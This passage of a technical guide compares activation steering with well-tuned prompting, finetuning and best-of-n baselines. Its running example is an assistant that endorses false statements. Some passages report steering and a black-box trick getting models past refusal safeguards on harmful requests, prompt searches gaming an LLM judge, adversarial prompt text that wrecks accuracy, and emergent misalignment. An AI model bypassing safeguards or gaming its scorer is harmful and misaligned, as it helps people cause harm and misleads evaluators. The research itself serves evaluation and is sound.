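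The proof then uses a fact about real-analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution has no chance of hitting. Since g is real-analytic in the weights, Mishra and colleagues only have to find one setting of the weights at which it isn't zero. They construct such settings by hand for each type of prompt pair. The probability of a match is therefore zero for a model with random starting weights. They extend this result to trained models using earlier work on what training preserves. Somebody could still choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but a further theorem shows that the two sequences almost surely diverge at the next.

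The theorem's assumptions are fairly mild. The model has to use real-analytic functions such as tanh or GELU, start from random weights and train for a finite number of steps. The examples behind the steering vector have to vary in length and wording. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, which is a bigger idealisation because computers round numbers, and rounding could make two different activations identical. Mishra and colleagues still found no matches in a model whose weights they had rounded to 4 bits.

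Mishra and colleagues also tested three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used an existing algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but always failed at the first token with steered ones. The algorithm considers only prompts of the same length as the original, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't fully test it. When they instead picked the closest token at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer.

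Steering can reach more states than prompting, but that does not mean it offers better control. The theorem concerns exact matches, and how close a prompt can come is an open question. The version for random vectors holds for vectors of any size, so a vector can take the model to a state that no prompt can reach and still be too small to change a single word of the output. Many of the other unreachable states are useless, such as those that produce incoherent answers under very strong steering.

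Different internal states can also produce similar behaviour. In another experiment, Mishra and colleagues steered models to answer requests they normally refuse, then tried to get the same effect with prompts containing up to 64 examples. With 32 or more examples the prompts often succeeded, but the activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. A developer who wants an assistant to endorse false statements less often has no reason to care which internal states produce that behaviour.

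White-box access sometimes seems to matter. When Mishra and colleagues tested 572 harmful requests, one simple black-box trick got past the safeguards of six ordinary models 77% to 99.7% of the time, compared with 98% to 100% for steering. On a seventh model, which had extra training to resist internal attacks, the trick never worked and steering succeeded 91% of the time. This is suggestive, but a single fixed trick is far from the best black-box attack, and the tests scored success by matching strings of text, which is a crude way to tell whether an answer was any good.

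The theorem compares steering only with prompts given to the unchanged model, so it doesn't give steering an advantage over finetuning, which can also produce new activations. It seems more relevant to safety evaluations. If a model misbehaves only when steered, the cause may be an internal state that no user could produce with a prompt. Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend reporting vulnerability to steering and vulnerability to prompts separately.

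### The example's permission sheet

The invented developer writes down the permissions before building any of the methods. Each method gets the same allowance:

| Permission | Allowance per method |
|---|---|
| Model access | Full access to weights and activations, and so also to text, probabilities and gradients |
| Labelled data | The same 200 conversations, for training, tuning or use in a prompt |
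| Training compute | 24 GPU-hours, including the tuning trials |
| Tuning trials | 20 |
| Cost per answer | Up to four generations |
| Judge calls | As many as the 20 trials need, but never to the judge that scores the final test |
| Help from a stronger model | Any help that one method gets is open to all |

The developer may not use the 400 test questions until every setting is fixed. The computing allowance leaves 72 minutes for each trial, which is plenty for LoRA on 200 conversations, so finetuning should not be excluded here for lack of time. That is probably not enough time to train a good SAE from scratch. The developer may download a ready-made one, since public models and datasets are also allowed for the other methods, but should report that someone else supplied the computing to train it.

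A combined method, such as steering plus a prompt or finetuning plus a prompt, counts as one method and gets 20 trials in total. The allowance of four generations also applies to steering. The developer may sample four steered answers and let a selector choose one, but would then have to compare it with the answer the same selector chooses from four prompted or finetuned answers.

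## Building the prompting baseline

Under the permission sheet, the prompt gets the same 200 labelled conversations and 20 tuning trials as any other method. Researchers who care mostly about steering may be tempted to stop at the first usable prompt, since it takes only a few minutes to write. The hypothetical developer uses 150 of the conversations to write prompts and the other 50 to score them.

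### From a plain instruction to a strong prompt

The baseline starts with a clear system instruction, which is text the model receives before the conversation begins. "Be accurate" is too vague. A better instruction is "If the user states something false, say so and give the correct fact. If the statement is true, agree." The second sentence is meant to keep the loss of agreement with true statements within the 2-point limit.

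Next, the developer asks a more capable model to write several versions. The developer should give that model the objective, both limits and some conversations in which the assistant went wrong.

The developer then adds worked examples to the prompt (few-shot prompting). Each example shows a user's statement followed by a good reply, and comes from the same labelled conversations used to compute the steering vector. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put three randomly chosen pairs of good and bad answers into their prompts, which mostly worked better than having no examples. The developer can easily improve on random choice by scoring several sets of examples and keeping the best. In some examples, the user's statement should be true, so that the assistant doesn't learn to disagree every time.

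If the assistant has to handle long conversations, the prompt should also include reminders near the end. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) tested these in simulated conversations where a model played a character. Repeating the full character description, or asking the model to reflect on it, slowed the later decline in character-typical behaviour by 22% to 38%. Adding an instruction about the specific behaviour that had slipped, only when drift passed a threshold, slowed it by 87%. For the invented assistant, "check the user's last claim before agreeing" is probably a better reminder than a copy of the whole prompt. Adding reminders only when drift passes a threshold requires measuring drift during the conversation, which the developer should include in the cost per answer.

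Some models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning on and off in four kinds of multi-step task, such as customer service and spreadsheet editing. Reasoning raised success rates by between 2.5 and 26 points, though one of the four comparisons used a different test set-up for the two modes. It also took roughly 3 to 4.5 times as many output tokens, which would use up most or all of the invented developer's allowance of four generations per answer. If the prompted assistant is allowed to reason first, the steered one should be too.

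A prompt has no strength setting of its own, but a developer who can read next-token probabilities can add one. The technique is classifier-free guidance, which runs the model both with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference. *DIAL* (2026), which uses it to train a steering method, gives the formula

p(token) ∝ p_without(token)^(1 − α) × p_with(token)^α

At α = 1 this is ordinary prompting, and larger values strengthen the instruction. If a prompt changes the probabilities in the Great Wall example from 67% for "Yes", 24% for "Actually" and 9% for "Well" to 40%, 50% and 10%, then setting α = 2 raises "Actually" to about 75% and lowers "Yes" to below 20%. *DIAL* reports that answers become less coherent beyond α = 2. The method needs two runs of the model for each token, which is within the invented developer's allowance, so the developer can tune the strength of the prompt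 as well as the strength of the steering.

### Automatic prompt search

The last step is to let a program revise the prompt. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced an optimiser of that name which works as follows:

1. Score the starting prompt on a fixed set of selection questions and put it in a pool.
2. Choose a prompt from the pool to revise. GEPA keeps the prompts that have the top score on at least one selection question, removes any that another prompt makes redundant, and draws one at random. Prompts that lead on more questions have a higher chance.
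3. Run the chosen prompt on a few training questions. Collect the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as a judge's explanation.
4. Show all this to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same few questions. If it does better than the old one, add it to the pool and score it on all the selection questions.
6. Repeat from the choice of a prompt until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the selection questions.

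GEPA is unusual in that it does not always revise the prompt with the highest average score. Suppose one prompt works well on false claims about geography, while another has a lower average but works better when users claim to be experts. A search that always revised the top scorer would lose whatever made the second prompt useful. On four tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA's selection rule improved the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the top scorer.

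GEPA raised the average score across six tasks from 45.2 to 54.9 on Qwen3 8B and from 53.0 to 65.2 on GPT-4.1 Mini. The tasks included mathematics, answering questions from several documents and following precise instructions. MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser that also selects worked examples, gained only 2.6 and 5.6 points, and its prompts were up to nine times as long as GEPA's. Agrawal and colleagues also finetuned Qwen3 8B with reinforcement learning, which gained 3.7 points using 24,000 practice runs per task, compared with about 3,900 on average for GEPA. Finetuning beat GEPA on competition mathematics. Still, a comparison that includes finetuning but not prompt optimisation could easily miss the best black-box method.

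Later tests have been more mixed. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA on two newer open models that reason before answering. On a set of mathematics problems, it raised one model's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% and the other's from 82.8% to 90.4%. But it did not improve accuracy on HotpotQA, a question-answering task where Agrawal and colleagues had found gains of 20 and 31 points. In a pilot that started from a hand-tuned prompt, neither GEPA nor a rival optimiser found a better one. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) reports that hand-written reasoning prompts beat GEPA's final prompt on both of its benchmarks for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and on algebra for GLM 5. The developer should therefore keep the hand-written prompts as candidates even after running a search.

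Singh and colleagues propose a simpler alternative, in which a coding agent gets a file of past transcripts and writes a better prompt in one go. The agent writes code to count errors across the whole file, then reads the transcripts that look most informative. In one customer-service task, it found that the model had made up identity details in 16 of 50 conversations, a pattern that GEPA's prompts never addressed. When all the optimisers had the same fixed data, the agent's prompts gained 16.6 points on average, at a cost of about $1.60 each, and GEPA's gained 10.9. When GEPA also had separate validation data, each method won on two of the four tasks.

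Any search can overfit the questions it uses for selection. Giummarra and colleagues found that the rival optimiser SkillOpt's score on HotpotQA rose from 0.62 to 0.78 on the selection questions but fell by 3 points on fresh ones. *p1* (2026), which proposes another optimiser, likewise found that GEPA tended to memorise its training questions on reasoning tasks.

A search can also exploit weaknesses in the scoring, especially if an LLM judge gives the scores. For instance, if the judge scores confident phrasing higher, the search may select a prompt that makes the assistant sound surer without making it more accurate. This is at least relatively easy to spot in a prompt, as the title of *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) suggests. The developer should check the highest-scoring prompt for instructions that would raise the judge's scores without making the responses better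 for users.

GEPA's budget is the number of answers scored, so the hypothetical developer's 20 trials on 50 practice questions would use 1,000. That is fewer than Agrawal and colleagues used on any task, but far more than the 120 that Singh and colleagues allowed. These gains were shown mainly on tasks with checkable answers, so it is less clear how much a search helps with tone or personality. Endorsement of false statements is fairly close to checkable, because the developer knows which statements are false.

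### AxBench's single prompt

The prompting baseline in AxBench, the concept-mention benchmark, could have been stronger. Wu and colleagues had a language model write one prompt for each concept. For each steering method, they generated answers to ten instructions at 14 strengths, chose the strength that scored best on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five. They tried the prompt only once on those five, with no alternative prompts to choose from.

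The request to the model that wrote the prompts also didn't match the scoring well. It asked for prompts that would bring in the concept even where this seemed out of context or didn't answer the question. But AxBench's combined score gives an irrelevant answer zero, however strongly it features the concept. Someone who knew this would have asked for answers that include the concept and still address the question.

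To equalise the tuning, researchers could draft 14 prompts per concept, score them all on the same five selection instructions with the same judge, and test the best one on the other five. This takes 75 answers per concept instead of five. The drafts should differ in substance, such as in how insistently they ask for the concept and how many examples they contain, because 14 paraphrases of the same prompt would vary much less than the steering strengths, which ranged from 0.2 to 5.

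Even then, five instructions are too few to tell similar prompts apart. If the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.8 on the scale from 0 to 2, an average over five has a standard error of about 0.36. Competent prompts will often differ by less than that. Choosing a steering strength is easier, because some strengths are so weak that the concept never appears and others are so strong that the text becomes incoherent. The fix would therefore probably help prompting somewhat less than choosing a strength helps steering, unless researchers also used more selection instructions.

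Prompting won the original study despite this asymmetry, which makes the result stronger. The asymmetry matters most for later claims that steering beats prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte, for example, report that their best method, which steers at every layer, outperformed prompting on all three models they tested for personality traits. A steering method that narrowly beats one untuned prompt might still lose to the best of 14 prompts. The problem persists in newer benchmarks. Xu and colleagues tuned steering strength on validation data but did not tune their prompts, which still came out ahead overall.

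### How prompts fail

A well-tuned prompt can still fail in several ways, and it's useful to know which, because a white-box method might help with only some of them.

Models follow instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations in which the user gave a rule at the start, such as not using pronouns, and an LLM judge checked every reply. Between the first and last turns, adherence to a single rule fell by 26% on average across 11 models, and by about 11% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. When users replaced the rule with a new one partway through, adherence returned to its initial level. The models could evidently still follow a rule late in a conversation if they had read it recently, which is a good reason to use reminders. To detect the decline, the developer has to plot errors against turn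 number, since a test made up of opening questions would miss it.

When the effect of an instruction fades, the model often returns to its usual behaviour. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that over a long dialogue, models told to play a character became less like that character and more like the same model with no character assigned. This suggests that a prompt has to continually counteract tendencies the model learned in training.

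Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how much the strength of such a habit matters. The experiment gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is", and told it not to use that word. Without the ban, the model's probability of giving the obvious answer was P₀. With the ban, the chance that it used the word anyway was roughly

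p = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P₀))

This gives 6% when P₀ is 0.1 and 42% when P₀ is 0.95. The formula predicts averages well, but individual prompts vary widely around it. To look for the same pattern, a developer can check whether a prompt's remaining failures are concentrated on inputs where the unprompted model was most likely to misbehave. If they are, rewording the prompt further may not help much.

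Bans can also backfire, because they put the unwanted word into the model's input. In Rana's experiment, the ban made the word more likely in 27% of the cases where it failed and in 13% of those where it worked. In most failures, then, the ban lowered the word's probability, but not by enough. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that the rebound begins immediately after a "do not mention" instruction and grows when longer or related text follows, while repetition helps suppress the word. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that a forbidden concept was still detectable in the model's activations, though less clearly than one the prompt had mentioned without forbidding it.

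The developer can check whether a ban is backfiring by counting the unwanted behaviour with and without it. The usual remedy is to tell the model what to do without naming what to avoid. These experiments tested words and concepts, so it's uncertain whether "do not endorse false statements" would backfire in the same way. Trying both a positive and a negative wording takes only one extra trial.

Finally, users can push a model away from its instructions, sometimes without meaning to. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) tests this with users who keep asking for changes such as "make it more novel" over six turns. It mainly measures how often a model breaks a constraint that it can still restate accurately, which rules out cases where the model has simply lost track of the instruction. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B exceeded its word limit after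 two turns of conflicting style requests, but complied again after a reminder of the rules. GPT-4.1 kept to the limit throughout.

Deliberate interference can do much more damage. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking text that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. Adding a few facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the instructions cut its accuracy from 76% to 10%. The model usually ended its reply with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. An optimiser searched for this worst case, so ordinary users are unlikely to find it by chance.

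The hypothetical developer spends the 20 trials on two hand-written instructions, six versions by a stronger model, four sets of worked examples and eight prompts from an automatic search. With the best prompt within both limits, the assistant endorses 7 of the 50 false statements in the practice questions, or 14%. On the 400 test questions, it endorses 72, or 18%, down from 40% without a prompt. The practice result was slightly too good because the developer chose the prompt based on that result. If most of the 72 remaining endorsements involve popular myths that the assistant almost certainly endorsed without a prompt, trained habit is the likely cause. If most occur when users insist, the next thing to try is a reminder after each objection.

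## Building the finetuning baseline

Finetuning has more variants than prompting, and bad settings can ruin any of them, so researchers can easily end up comparing a steering method with a badly trained model. The hypothetical developer starts with the variant that needs the least compute and tries the others while trials remain. As before, 150 of the 200 labelled conversations are for training and 50 are for scoring.

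### Supervised training on good replies

In supervised training, the developer supplies good replies, and a procedure adjusts the weights to make those replies more probable. It does so by reducing a number called the loss:

L(θ) = −Σᵢ Σₜ log p_θ(zᵢ,ₜ | xᵢ, zᵢ,<ₜ)

θ is the set of weights that training may change, xᵢ is the i-th conversation up to the reply, zᵢ,ₜ is the t-th token of the good reply, zᵢ,<ₜ is the part of the reply before that token, and p_θ is the probability the model gives the token. In the Great Wall example, "Actually" has a probability of 24%, so it adds −log 0.24, or about 1.43, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 80%, the token adds only 0.22. The sums skip the user's tokens, so the model doesn't learn to produce the false statements.

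Some of the good replies should agree with true statements, as with the worked examples in the prompt. The quality of the dataset matters more than its size. *Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview for engineers, describes a chatbot experiment in which the smaller of two datasets gave the better result.

The developer should begin with LoRA, which replaces a weight matrix W with W + α·A·B and trains only A and B. A has r columns and B has r rows, where r is a small number called the rank that sets the adapter's size. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Full finetuning with the usual optimiser also needs roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 128 gigabytes for the 8-billion-parameter assistant, which is more than most GPUs have.

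LoRA is usually a good guide to what full finetuning would show. *VERS* (2026) tested whether answers from a steered model make better training data than ordinary answers, using Qwen3-1.7B and about 13,600 mathematics questions. LoRA and full finetuning led to the same conclusion in every comparison. The developer can therefore search for a good recipe with LoRA, then repeat the best one with full finetuning.

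LoRA also adds little to the memory and compute needed to run a model. *On representation steering* (Zhengxuan Wu, 2025) estimates that a rank-8 adapter at one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model increases memory use by about 0.4% with 4,096 tokens of text, compared with 0.02% for a steering vector. Either method increases compute by a few thousandths of a percent at most.

### Training on preferences and rewards

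Supervised training shows the model what to do, but not what to avoid. Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same message, one good and one bad. The most popular method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss for one pair is

L(θ) = −log σ( β · [ log( p_θ(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( p_θ(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here x is the conversation, y⁺ the good reply and y⁻ the bad one. The model in training gives a reply probability p_θ, and the original model gives it p₀. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive number β controls how far the model can move from the original.

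Suppose training has doubled the probability of the good reply and halved that of the bad one. The term in square brackets is then about 1.39. If β is 2, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.06 and can't fall much further. If β is 0.1, it has fallen only to 0.63, and training keeps widening the gap between the two probabilities. A smaller β therefore lets training change the model more.

Pairs are easy to collect for the invented assistant because it endorses 40% of the false statements and so produces plenty of bad replies itself. They can be scarce when a model rarely fails. *VERS* skipped one preference recipe on an 8-billion-parameter model because the model already solved about 96% of the training questions, leaving too few hard questions with both a right and a wrong answer.

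The evidence on whether DPO is better than supervised training is mixed. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained biases into Llama-3.1-8B, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, to create test cases for auditing tools. Among models that had learned the bias well enough, those trained with DPO kept more of the original model's medical accuracy. Their scores were 0.10 to 0.17 higher on a scale where 1 means no change.

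DPO's tie to the original model can also hurt its performance. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a close relative of DPO to train LoRA adapters on the AxBench task of mentioning a given concept. This method scored about 0.15 to 0.21 on Gemma-2 models, while ordinary supervised training scored 0.55 to 0.72. They suspect that it fails when the original model is very unlikely to produce the desired reply, as when a programming answer has to mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Correcting a false statement is much less unusual, so DPO is worth several trials in the invented example.

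Reinforcement learning doesn't need example replies. The model writes its own, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A suitable reward here would be 1 for correcting a false statement or agreeing with a true one, and 0 otherwise. Rewarding only corrections would encourage the model to contradict true statements too.

The main drawback of reinforcement learning is the number of replies to judge. Sampling eight replies to each of 150 statements, over three passes, would mean judging 3,600 replies, compared with 1,000 for scoring all 20 trials. The hypothetical developer therefore leaves reinforcement learning out. Leaving it out is harder to justify when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or coding.

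### Training the prompt into the model

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it does with one. The developer runs the assistant with the best prompt from the previous section, deletes the prompt from the transcripts, and finetunes the assistant on what remains. The developer knows which statements are false, so they can easily discard the replies in which the prompt failed. The finetuned assistant may then do better than the prompted one.

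Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, used a version of this for five of their 11 tasks. They gave the task instructions to a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, and trained the smaller models on its answers without the instructions. Training on the assistant's own prompted replies instead avoids passing on the stronger model's knowledge.

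Context distillation is especially relevant to one of Open Philanthropy's suggestions, that steering might help with tasks that need long, detailed prompts. Finetuning a model this way can also remove the need for the prompt, so an experiment that compares steering only with the long prompt leaves out the most obvious alternative.

### Finding the settings

Four settings need a proper search.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, is usually the most important setting. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues searched rates between 0.0003 and 0.001 for LoRA on the smaller model, but between 0.00001 and 0.00004 for full finetuning, so a rate copied from one method to the other would probably fail.

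A developer can vary the number of passes through the data without extra training runs by saving the model after each pass. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) did this with preference training through OpenAI's finetuning service, saving models after one, two and three passes at each of four values of β, which gave 12 versions from four runs. Each saved version that the developer scores still counts as a trial.

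Adapter size can matter in either direction. A larger adapter can learn more complicated changes but may also need a lower learning rate.

The last setting is the data mix, including the shares of true statements and ordinary conversation. Adding ordinary chat is a common way to limit side effects, but it can cause others. When Wang, Bau and Wallace mixed equal amounts of chat and task data, the models' written reasoning became less like the original model's in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning used bullet lists, up from 1.5%, because the models had picked up the dataset's style. Using the assistant's own replies for the chat data should reduce this problem.

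A finetuned model can have a strength setting, as a steering vector does. Multiplying LoRA's α by a number between 0 and 1 moves the model partway back to the original, so the developer can get several versions without more training. In one example from Wang, Bau and Wallace, the trained bias was as frequent at 80% strength as at full strength. Medical accuracy, relative to the original model, rose from 0.82 to 0.97 as they lowered the strength further.

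Several signs suggest that a finetuning baseline is under-tuned. If the best learning rate is the highest or lowest one tried, the search was too narrow. If the training loss has hardly fallen, the model needs more passes over the data or a higher learning rate. It's also suspicious if more data makes a method worse, if a larger model does worse than a smaller one, or if the finetuned model does worse than the original model on the task it was finetuned for.

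AxBench has some of these problems. Wu and colleagues gave each concept 144 examples, half with the concept and half without, but finetuning used only the 72 with it. Because of limited compute, they ran full finetuning on just 20 of the 500 concepts, and only on the smaller model. They didn't adjust the strength of the finetuned models or the prompts. LoRA's score fell from about 0.64 on the smaller model to 0.59 on the larger one, while prompting improved greatly, which suggests that LoRA's settings on the larger model weren't good.

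The later study by Wu, Yu and colleagues trained LoRA on 72 pairs of replies per concept with a new preference objective called RePS, and tried it at several strengths. LoRA's score rose to about 0.80 on the smaller model, above the 0.70 to 0.73 for prompting, but only to 0.63 on the larger one. Wu, Yu and colleagues used 72 search runs for each combination of method and objective, and acknowledge that a more exhaustive search might improve LoRA's results.

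### Steering and finetuning with equal data

One of the main arguments for white-box methods is that steering needs less data than finetuning. Hsu and colleagues tested this in the most detail, comparing methods on four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 11 tasks, such as translation, step-by-step mathematics and making film reviews positive. Their own method, CLAS, uses a fixed steering vector at each layer but learns how strongly to apply it to each token, using the same supervised loss as finetuning. The scores below are averages over the four models, in percent.

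| Example answers | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT | Plain steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.3 | 68.8 | 68.3 | 66.2 |
| 100 | 82.7 | 85.0 | 82.3 | not tested |
| 450 | 83.9 | 81.2 | 82.4 | not tested |

With ten answers, CLAS had a large lead. But plain steering, which is what most people mean by "steering", did worse than LoRA on three of the four models. With 100 answers, LoRA was slightly ahead of CLAS on average.

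CLAS's lead at ten answers also depends heavily on one task, getting models to answer harmful requests, where LoRA scored 1% or 2%. That was no better than the original models, so something had probably gone wrong with the training or its data. Without this task, the averages are 79.1 for CLAS and 75.5 for LoRA.

LoRA's settings were probably poor too. With ten examples, batches of ten and at most eight passes, training updated the weights at most eight times. CLAS had equally few updates, but one part of it had its own learning rate, at least 33 times as high as LoRA's. Hsu and colleagues also tried three adapter sizes, with a lower learning rate for the two larger ones, and found no consistent improvement. But with the best size for each model, LoRA averages 79.3 when the harmful-request task is excluded, and CLAS no longer leads. This comparison favors LoRA because it uses the test results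 to choose the sizes, but it shows how much the outcome depends on tuning. LoRA's scores also fell on all four models when the training data grew from 100 to 450 answers, another sign that one group of settings didn't suit every data size.

The data was also not quite equal. CLAS and plain steering used an additional 50 to 200 prompts, labelled by whether they contained the task instructions. Such labels take much less work to produce than full answers, so this may be a practical advantage. But if finetuning had been allowed to use the same instructions, it could have used them to generate more training answers by context distillation.

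On six of the 11 tasks, CLAS did about as well with random directions as with the ones computed from the model's activations. Training a small number of parameters may be enough on those tasks, whatever the directions represent, so part of CLAS's efficiency may have little to do with finding the right direction.

Other results are mixed. With the same 72 pairs per concept, Wu, Yu and colleagues found that LoRA beat a trained steering vector on the 2-billion-parameter model. The vector scored clearly higher on the two larger models, by 1.23 to 0.95 at 12 billion parameters and 1.27 to 0.98 at 27 billion. Some steering methods also need a fair amount of data. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports that its method needed 300 to 500 pairs to do as well as it did with 1,000.

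The kind of change may matter as much as the number of examples. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found that in image and video generators, steering vectors recovered the gains from reinforcement learning at least as well as LoRA adapters of the same size. But the adapters were better at reproducing what supervised finetuning had taught, such as a particular person's face. If language models are similar, a vector may be enough to bring out an ability the model already has, while new knowledge needs finetuning.

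There is reasonable evidence that trained steering methods can do well with about ten example answers, but little evidence that they keep a general advantage with 100 or more. The hypothetical developer has 200 conversations, so data efficiency alone is a weak reason to expect steering to outperform finetuning.

### How finetuning fails

A model overfits when it learns the training examples too specifically. The usual sign is that the loss keeps falling on the training conversations but starts rising on the 50 others. Hsu and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the version with the lowest loss on separate examples. That check can miss overfitting to familiar topics, so the developer still needs to test the model with the questions on unfamiliar topics.

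Finetuning can also damage abilities that the target test doesn't measure. Wang, Bau and Wallace compared two models that showed a trained behaviour equally often, about 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. The researchers recommend testing both multiple-choice knowledge and the quality of open-ended conversation. A model that can no longer hold a conversation may still pick the right option on a multiple-choice test.

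The third failure is that training a model on one behaviour also changes others. When Hsu and colleagues used ten examples to train models to refuse toxic requests, LoRA lowered the three larger models' success at rewriting film reviews by 62 to 95 points, while plain steering lowered it by 3 to 14. But steering did more harm when the target was step-by-step mathematics. It lowered the two larger Llama models' average scores across all the tasks by 14 and 13 points, compared with 5 and 3 for LoRA.

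Finetuning can have stranger side effects than extra refusals. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that finetuning models to write insecure code made them give malicious answers to unrelated questions, a result known as emergent misalignment. Some researchers steer models during training to prevent such side effects. To detect them, the developer should ask open-ended questions unrelated to the training data and compare the answers with the original model's. For behaviour that should appear only under certain conditions, Wang, Bau and Wallace test matched inputs with and without the trigger. The equivalent here is to present true and false statements in the same wording.

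The hypothetical developer uses eight of the 20 trials for supervised LoRA, testing four learning rates and scoring each after three and six passes. The developer uses another four to vary adapter size and data mix, four for DPO, two for context distillation and two for full finetuning. The best version within both limits is a supervised LoRA adapter, which the developer retrains on all 200 conversations with the same settings. On the 400 test questions, the assistant now endorses 48 false statements, or 12%, compared with 18% for the best prompt.

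## Building the best-of-n baseline

Prompting and finetuning both make the assistant more likely to correct a false statement. Best-of-n leaves the assistant's probabilities unchanged, samples n replies, and shows the user only the one that the selector scores highest. This works only if the replies differ and the selector gives better replies higher scores.

### Varied samples and a good selector

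The developer controls variety mainly through the temperature, a number that divides the token scores before the softmax step. In the Great Wall example, a reply has a 24% chance of opening with "Actually" at a temperature of 1, so at least one of four replies does so about 67% of the time. At a temperature of 2, these figures rise to 31% and 77%, and at 0.5 they fall to 12% and 39%. High temperatures also make nonsensical tokens more common, so the developer has to tune the temperature.

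The selector can be a simple rule, a program that runs tests on code, or a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a reply. The selector must not use the labels that mark which statements are false, because the deployed assistant won't have them.

Training a new selector on the 200 labelled conversations would probably fail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. They used models from the GPT-3 series, and newer ones may need less data. Still, prompting a copy of the assistant to rate each reply's accuracy is safer, so the hypothetical developer does that. The copy writes only a number, so rating a reply takes much less compute than generating another one.

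For questions with short answers, the developer can take a majority vote instead of using a selector. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that voting outperformed best-of-n on mathematics and science problems. But voting only amplifies the model's existing tendency. If the assistant endorses a statement a third of the time, a majority vote among three replies endorses it 26% of the time, while a perfect selector would reduce this to 4%. If the assistant endorses a statement more than half the time, a vote endorses it even more often than a single reply would.

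### What four samples can fix

If each reply is good with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one good reply among n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If every test question had the same 40% risk of endorsement, all four replies would fail on about 2.6% of the questions (0.4⁴), and a perfect selector would cut the 160 endorsements to about 10.

That estimate is much too optimistic if some questions are harder than others. Suppose instead that the assistant always endorses the false statement in 10% of the questions and does so a third of the time in the other 90%. The overall rate is still 40%, but with four samples and a perfect selector it falls only to

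0.10 + 0.90 × (1/3)⁴ = 0.10 + 0.90/81 ≈ 11%

If the model never gives a good reply to 10% of questions, best-of-n can't bring the failure rate below 10%, however many samples it uses. The developer can look for such questions by sampling 20 replies to each practice question and counting the questions that never get a good one.

The developer uses the 20 trials to test the combinations of four temperatures and five selector prompts. With the best combination, the assistant endorses 60 of the 400 false statements, or 15%. About 40 of these are statements it always endorses, and for another four or five, all four replies happened to be bad. For the remaining 15 or so, the selector chose a bad reply when a good one was available, sometimes because it also judged the false statement to be true. Best-of-n does better than the best prompt (18%) and worse than finetuning (12%).

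Best-of-n can only select from replies the model generates. Selection does not change the chance that each sample is a given reply, so it can make that reply at most n times as likely. If the assistant gives a correction once in 1,000 attempts, sampling four replies and selecting one will deliver that correction to the user at most four times in 1,000. Prompting, finetuning and steering do not have this limit. A developer can overcome the limit by sampling from the prompted or finetuned assistant, if that version gives the right answer at least sometimes.

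### How far selection moves the model

The limit also makes large side effects less likely, because every reply is one that the original model could have given. Researchers usually measure the overall change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each reply, one takes the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made it, then averages over the replies that users would see. For best-of-n, this divergence is at most

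log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking each reply by u, the share of possible replies that score lower. For a single random reply, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. The result is 0.64 nats (units of natural logarithm) for n = 4 and only 5.9 for n = 1,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. If a model has only two possible replies, each with a probability of 50%, the divergence is 0.46 nats for n = 4 and never exceeds 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is most accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same reply twice. The paper also shows that the selected reply beats a fresh single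 reply at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4.

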